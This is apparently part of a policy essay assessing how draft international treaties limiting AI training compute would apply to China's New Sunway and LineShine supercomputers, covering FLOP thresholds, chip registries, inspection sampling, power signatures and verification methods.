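Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto its decisions. The draft treats training runs according to their size:

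| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training for a model older than the agreement | Banned |

These limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose low limits partly because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

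You can't tell from a finished model how many FLOP were used to train it, so the proposals start by counting chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests starting at the factories, because fewer than two dozen could make chips at 14 nanometres or below at the time, and cameras could monitor their key machines. A directory would record who owns each finished chip, and if a chip disappeared, its last known owner would be held responsible.

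The draft treaty would also require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape the rule could break the ban only slowly.

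Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips had been doing. Shavit's solution is for each chip to save a snapshot of the model's parameters now and then, so that inspectors can check a random sample of chips. If a fraction *q* of the chips took part in a forbidden run and each kept a record of it, the chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of *s* chips is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*

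At BaGuaLu's best speed, about 2,600 New Sunway nodes could do 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is 2.4% of the machine, so inspectors would need to check about 95 nodes for a 90% chance of finding one that took part. If the run had used every node, checking one would be enough. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips within a month of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

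But chips need special hardware to prove that their records are accurate. Shavit notes that many chips already sold don't have it. No published description of the SW26010-Pro mentions any such hardware, so inspectors would need other methods for New Sunway.

### Chips without sales records

Inspectors would rely heavily on sales records to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting these records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. They expect that even secret government projects will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. New Sunway is a counterexample, since its processors were designed in China, probably made in a Chinese foundry, and apparently never sold on the market. Even complete records from Nvidia and TSMC might not reveal that the machine exists.

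This is a real gap, but it would be smaller under a treaty that China had joined, because monitors would also work in Chinese chip factories and production of AI chips would have to stop wherever monitoring wasn't possible. Chips made before the treaty would still be hard to account for. Suppose SMIC's records showed that it had processed 2,400 wafers of SW26010-Pro chips. At the 90 chips per wafer assumed earlier, that would mean 108,000 working processors if half of them worked and 216,000 if they all did. Inspectors who knew only the number of wafers couldn't rule out a second New Sunway. Test and packaging records would narrow the range, but these would also come from Chinese companies.

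New Sunway is also a small part of the problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. New Sunway's peak 16-bit speed equals that of about 6,000 H100s. If foreign records are incomplete, missing China's home-made AI accelerators matters more than missing its supercomputers, because the accelerators provide far more computing power.

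A small secret machine might be a better use of domestic chips than a large famous one. The 2,600 nodes in the sampling example would draw only one or two megawatts. They would need fewer than 60 wafers if half the chips worked, and a factory might be able to write those wafers off as scrap. The nodes' peak speed equals that of about 145 H100s, which is nine times the limit for undeclared clusters, but they would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues consider it unclear whether inspectors could find a cluster of 1,000 H100s, and expect difficulty below 100. But about 80 smuggled H100s running at 40% utilisation could do the same job, so anyone who already had those would have little reason to use Sunway chips.

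### Is it an AI chip?

A treaty that limits AI chips has to define them, and supercomputer processors are an awkward case. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, ran into this when they compiled data on 500 machines. If a processor wasn't already in an existing dataset of machine-learning hardware, they looked for certain features, including these:

| Feature | SW26010-Pro | LX2 |
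|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in formats such as FP16 or INT8 | Yes | Yes |
| Dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication | None known | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | No | Yes |

Pilz and colleagues also asked whether anyone had used the chip to train a notable model, and it is debatable whether BaGuaLu counts as one. They say in a footnote that they were unsure about including the SW26010-Pro because it mainly serves as a CPU. They included it because it supports 16-bit arithmetic and New Sunway was among the ten fastest AI supercomputers of its time. Epoch AI, which maintains the data, says AI supercomputers typically rely on accelerators rather than CPUs. A strict reading of that description would exclude both New Sunway and LineShine.

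To include a machine in their dataset, Pilz and colleagues also required it to have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of its day. New Sunway easily met this threshold in 2021. Now it would reach only about 0.9% of the earlier estimate for Colossus 2 in 16-bit arithmetic, while LineShine would reach about 1.6%. A machine identical to New Sunway would therefore probably be too small for the dataset if it were switched on today.

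Performance scores avoid the argument over what a chip is for. The American measure, total processing performance, is speed times bit length, and a chip's highest score counts:

| Chip and format | Trillion operations per second | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SW26010-Pro, FP16 | 55.3 | 16 | 885 |
| SW26010-Pro, FP64 | 14.03 | 64 | 898 |
| LX2, FP16 | 240 | 16 | 3,840 |
| LX2, INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) | 960 | 8 | 7,680 |
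| H100, FP16 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |

The SW26010-Pro reaches less than a fifth of the main US export threshold of 4,800. The LX2 exceeds the threshold only because of its 8-bit mode, and would be 20% below it in FP16. The documented training runs on LineShine used BF16 and FP32, so no one is known to have trained on that machine in the 8-bit mode that puts the LX2 over the threshold.

A threshold for single chips misses New Sunway, however many chips the machine has. Its 107,000 processors have a combined score of about 95 million, nearly eight times the 12 million that the United States now lets a data centre offer Chinese companies remotely without a licence.

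Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they apply their limit to whole clusters and give "every supercomputer" as an example of what it covers. On New Sunway, 287 nodes, slightly more than one supernode, would exceed the computing limit of 16 H100s. If the nodes' ordinary memory counts as accelerator memory, just 14 nodes would exceed the memory limit.

This definition covers New Sunway, but it also covers many machines that nobody would choose for AI. TaihuLight has no known fast 16-bit mode, yet its peak speed is eight times the limit. The treaty would also cover computers used by weather centres, universities and militaries. Scher and colleagues accept this, and would require the owners to show that they aren't using these machines for dangerous AI work.

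The proposed agreement also needs a more precise unit. It defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 TFLOPS in FP16 or a processing score of 15,824. The two definitions match for an H100 but not for an LX2, so LineShine has about 11,000 H100-equivalents by the FP16 definition and 22,000 by the score. Both figures are far above the threshold of 16, but the difference would matter in a treaty that gave each country a quota.

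Chip factory inspectors would still have to decide which products to follow, because the draft requires monitoring of AI chip production but doesn't restrict sales of other advanced chips between member countries. Scher and colleagues expect to recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix circuits. The LX2 has both, though only 32 GB of the memory. The SW26010-Pro has neither, so inspectors could take it for an ordinary processor. But the draft allows its definition of AI chips to include hardware that people can "effectively" repurpose for AI, and the BaGuaLu paper would be good evidence for listing the SW26010-Pro by name.

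### Ten days or thirteen years

At the best documented training speeds, 1.18 EFLOPS for New Sunway and 1.54 for LineShine, the whole machines would reach each limit in these times, without failures:

| Training FLOP | Role in the proposals | New Sunway | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval needed above this | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 10^23 | Limit on further training of older models | 24 hours | 18 hours |
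| 10^24 | Ban on new models | 10 days | 7.5 days |
| 10^25 | Shavit's example for worldwide inspections | 98 days | 75 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | None (25 times a common estimate for GPT-4) | more than 13 years | about 10 years |

Either machine could be used to break the draft treaty's ban on new models in less than two weeks. The limit on older models is even easier to break, since anyone can download an open-weight model and continue training it. If an agreement instead allowed runs of up to 10^26 FLOP, New Sunway would need more than two and a half years of uninterrupted training to reach the limit.

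BaGuaLu's training would have been legal under the treaty. The run behind its published learning curve used less than a fifth of the computation that would require approval. The model with 174 trillion parameters ran too briefly to come near the ban, and the thresholds don't depend on the number of parameters. China would have to declare New Sunway, but would not have to ask permission for the BaGuaLu experiment.

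Without exemptions, a limit of 10^22 FLOP would delay a lot of harmless research. One pass through the data for the larger atomic model on LineShine would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the team would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve it in person. The total under the draft's rules might be higher, because the model trains in FP32 and the rules convert operations to their FP16 equivalent when this gives a higher figure. The coalition could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and materials science seems a reasonable candidate.

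Even without upgrades, a machine becomes more dangerous if training algorithms keep improving. At the historical rate of a threefold efficiency gain per year, a model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would need about 6 × 10^24 after four years, and New Sunway could train it in two months instead of 13 years. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on training methods for this reason. Such restrictions may succeed, and the historical rate may not continue anyway, but if an agreement left out New Sunway because of its present capacity, the parties would have to review that decision every few years.

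### What outsiders can see

Supercomputers like these are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and power supply. New Sunway has less computing power than that, but it draws somewhere between 35 and 70 MW, as much as 25,000 to 50,000 H100s with their cooling and other equipment. LineShine's 42 MW would supply about 30,000. An inefficient machine needs a larger electricity connection for the same amount of training, so it is easier to find than an efficient machine of the same speed.

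People also write publicly about such machines. According to Tom's Hardware, New Sunway and Tianhe-3 both became known through papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing, although neither was ever on the TOP500 list. Scientists writing about New Sunway published its node count, memory and network layout, which is much of what an inspector would want in a register.

This kind of knowledge is patchy, however. The Next Platform guessed early on that New Sunway's chip had twice as many compute elements as the old one and ran at the same clock speed. It actually had 50% more and ran considerably faster. Even the machine's location isn't public, though American intelligence agencies probably know it. A team that was breaking a treaty also wouldn't publish a paper about its work.

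Finding the building is easier than determining what the machine inside is computing. A satellite image can't show whether it is running a language model or a climate model, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell even from the chip whether it is training a neural network or doing some other heavy computation. On New Sunway, scientific computing and neural network training overlap. The quantum chemistry team trained a neural network on most of the machine, and the climate model generated the same kind of all-to-all traffic that BaGuaLu relies on.

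Scher and colleagues suggest restricting what declared machines can do, for example by blocking certain number formats. Blocking 16-bit arithmetic would hardly help on New Sunway, where BaGuaLu reached 0.647 EFLOPS in FP32. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take 18 days instead of ten.

Cutting the links between supernodes would work much better. A single supernode would need roughly seven to ten years for the same run, depending on how much the shorter distances raised its utilisation. But this would end the large simulations that the machine exists for, so its owners would not agree to it.

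That leaves checking how the machine spends its time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing was what the owner claims, and that there was no undeclared computing. The paper describes six ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips, which record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
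- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The security features inside the chips are the least promising for New Sunway. Baker and colleagues see untrusted suppliers as a severe problem, and here the organisations that designed the chip belong to the country under inspection. Devices attached from outside partly avoid this problem. Inspectors could meter the power supply, obtain a list of jobs from the operators, rerun small parts of some of them, and check that the declared work adds up to the measured total. They would need their own Sunway nodes for the reruns and would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with those nodes.

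How precisely inspectors must account for the machine's time depends on the training limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take ten days, or 2.7% of a year, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of the year. An operator could hide the run among repairs, tests and failed jobs, perhaps a few hours at a time. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than a quarter of the year, and other users would notice how often the machine was unavailable.

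Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers have developed them much further. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation. They may work fairly well here, because few people can write fast AI code for Sunway chips and many of them are named on papers about it. But these people may be reluctant to talk. The BaGuaLu team member who spoke to the South China Morning Post did so only anonymously.

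### Matching 100,000 H100s

To match a large AI data centre running 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, China would have to build 34 New Sunways in secret, assuming each ran at BaGuaLu's best speed. If better software raised each machine to 2 EFLOPS, the optimistic case described earlier, 20 would be enough. The H100s would together sustain about 40 EFLOPS and complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

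| | 100,000 H100s | 20 New Sunways | 34 New Sunways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 100,000 | 2.1 million | 3.6 million |
| Power | 140 MW | 700 to 1,400 MW | 1,200 to 2,400 MW |
| Wafers at half yield | not estimated | 48,000 | 82,000 |

The power demand alone would make this nearly impossible to conceal, since even the lowest figure is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If SMIC could make 5,000 suitable wafers a month, the cautious figure used earlier, making the chips would take all of that capacity for 10 to 16 months. Unless the machines trained separate models, they would also have to exchange data over links with even less bandwidth than those between supernodes.

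LineShines would be a better choice, but China would still need about 26 of them at the speed of the satellite run, drawing around 1,100 MW, or nine drawing 380 MW if their software reached 40% utilisation. Tom's Hardware notes that CPU-only machines reduce the need for foreign accelerators and software, but are usually less power-efficient and deliver less AI computing. A government that wanted a secret AI programme of this size would do better to use accelerators, though it would still have to hide a very large power supply.

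### Ignore them or declare them?

There is a respectable case for leaving national supercomputers out of an agreement. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell from about 60% to 15%. The performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, so a machine that isn't upgraded soon becomes unimportant. Tom's Hardware praises LineShine's FP64 performance but says it isn't a world-leading AI training machine. Some proposals also cover only large projects. Baker and colleagues address projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and Shavit accepts that ordinary processors and older chips will set a minimum size for the runs that inspectors can reliably detect.

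Scher and colleagues would require all such machines to be declared and monitored, because they consider a single violation potentially catastrophic. With a ban at 10^24 FLOP, they are right to include New Sunway and LineShine. Inspectors should not search the country for clusters of 17 H100s while exempting a machine with the peak speed of 6,000. Even under a much higher limit, registering the machines seems worthwhile. There are only a few of this size, so it would cost little, and inspectors would learn how many Chinese-made processors the country had already installed. Continuous monitoring is more expensive, and under the higher limit it could wait until better software or algorithms made a forbidden run feasible.

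The same rule would apply to American supercomputers. According to Pilz and colleagues, El Capitan had 22% of the performance of Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. El Capitan's performance is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, which is seven times that of New Sunway and four times that of LineShine. It belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and the United States suspects China's supercomputing centres of similar work. For sensitive sites like these, Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. China is unlikely to accept even this lighter inspection of New Sunway unless the United States accepts it for El Capitan.
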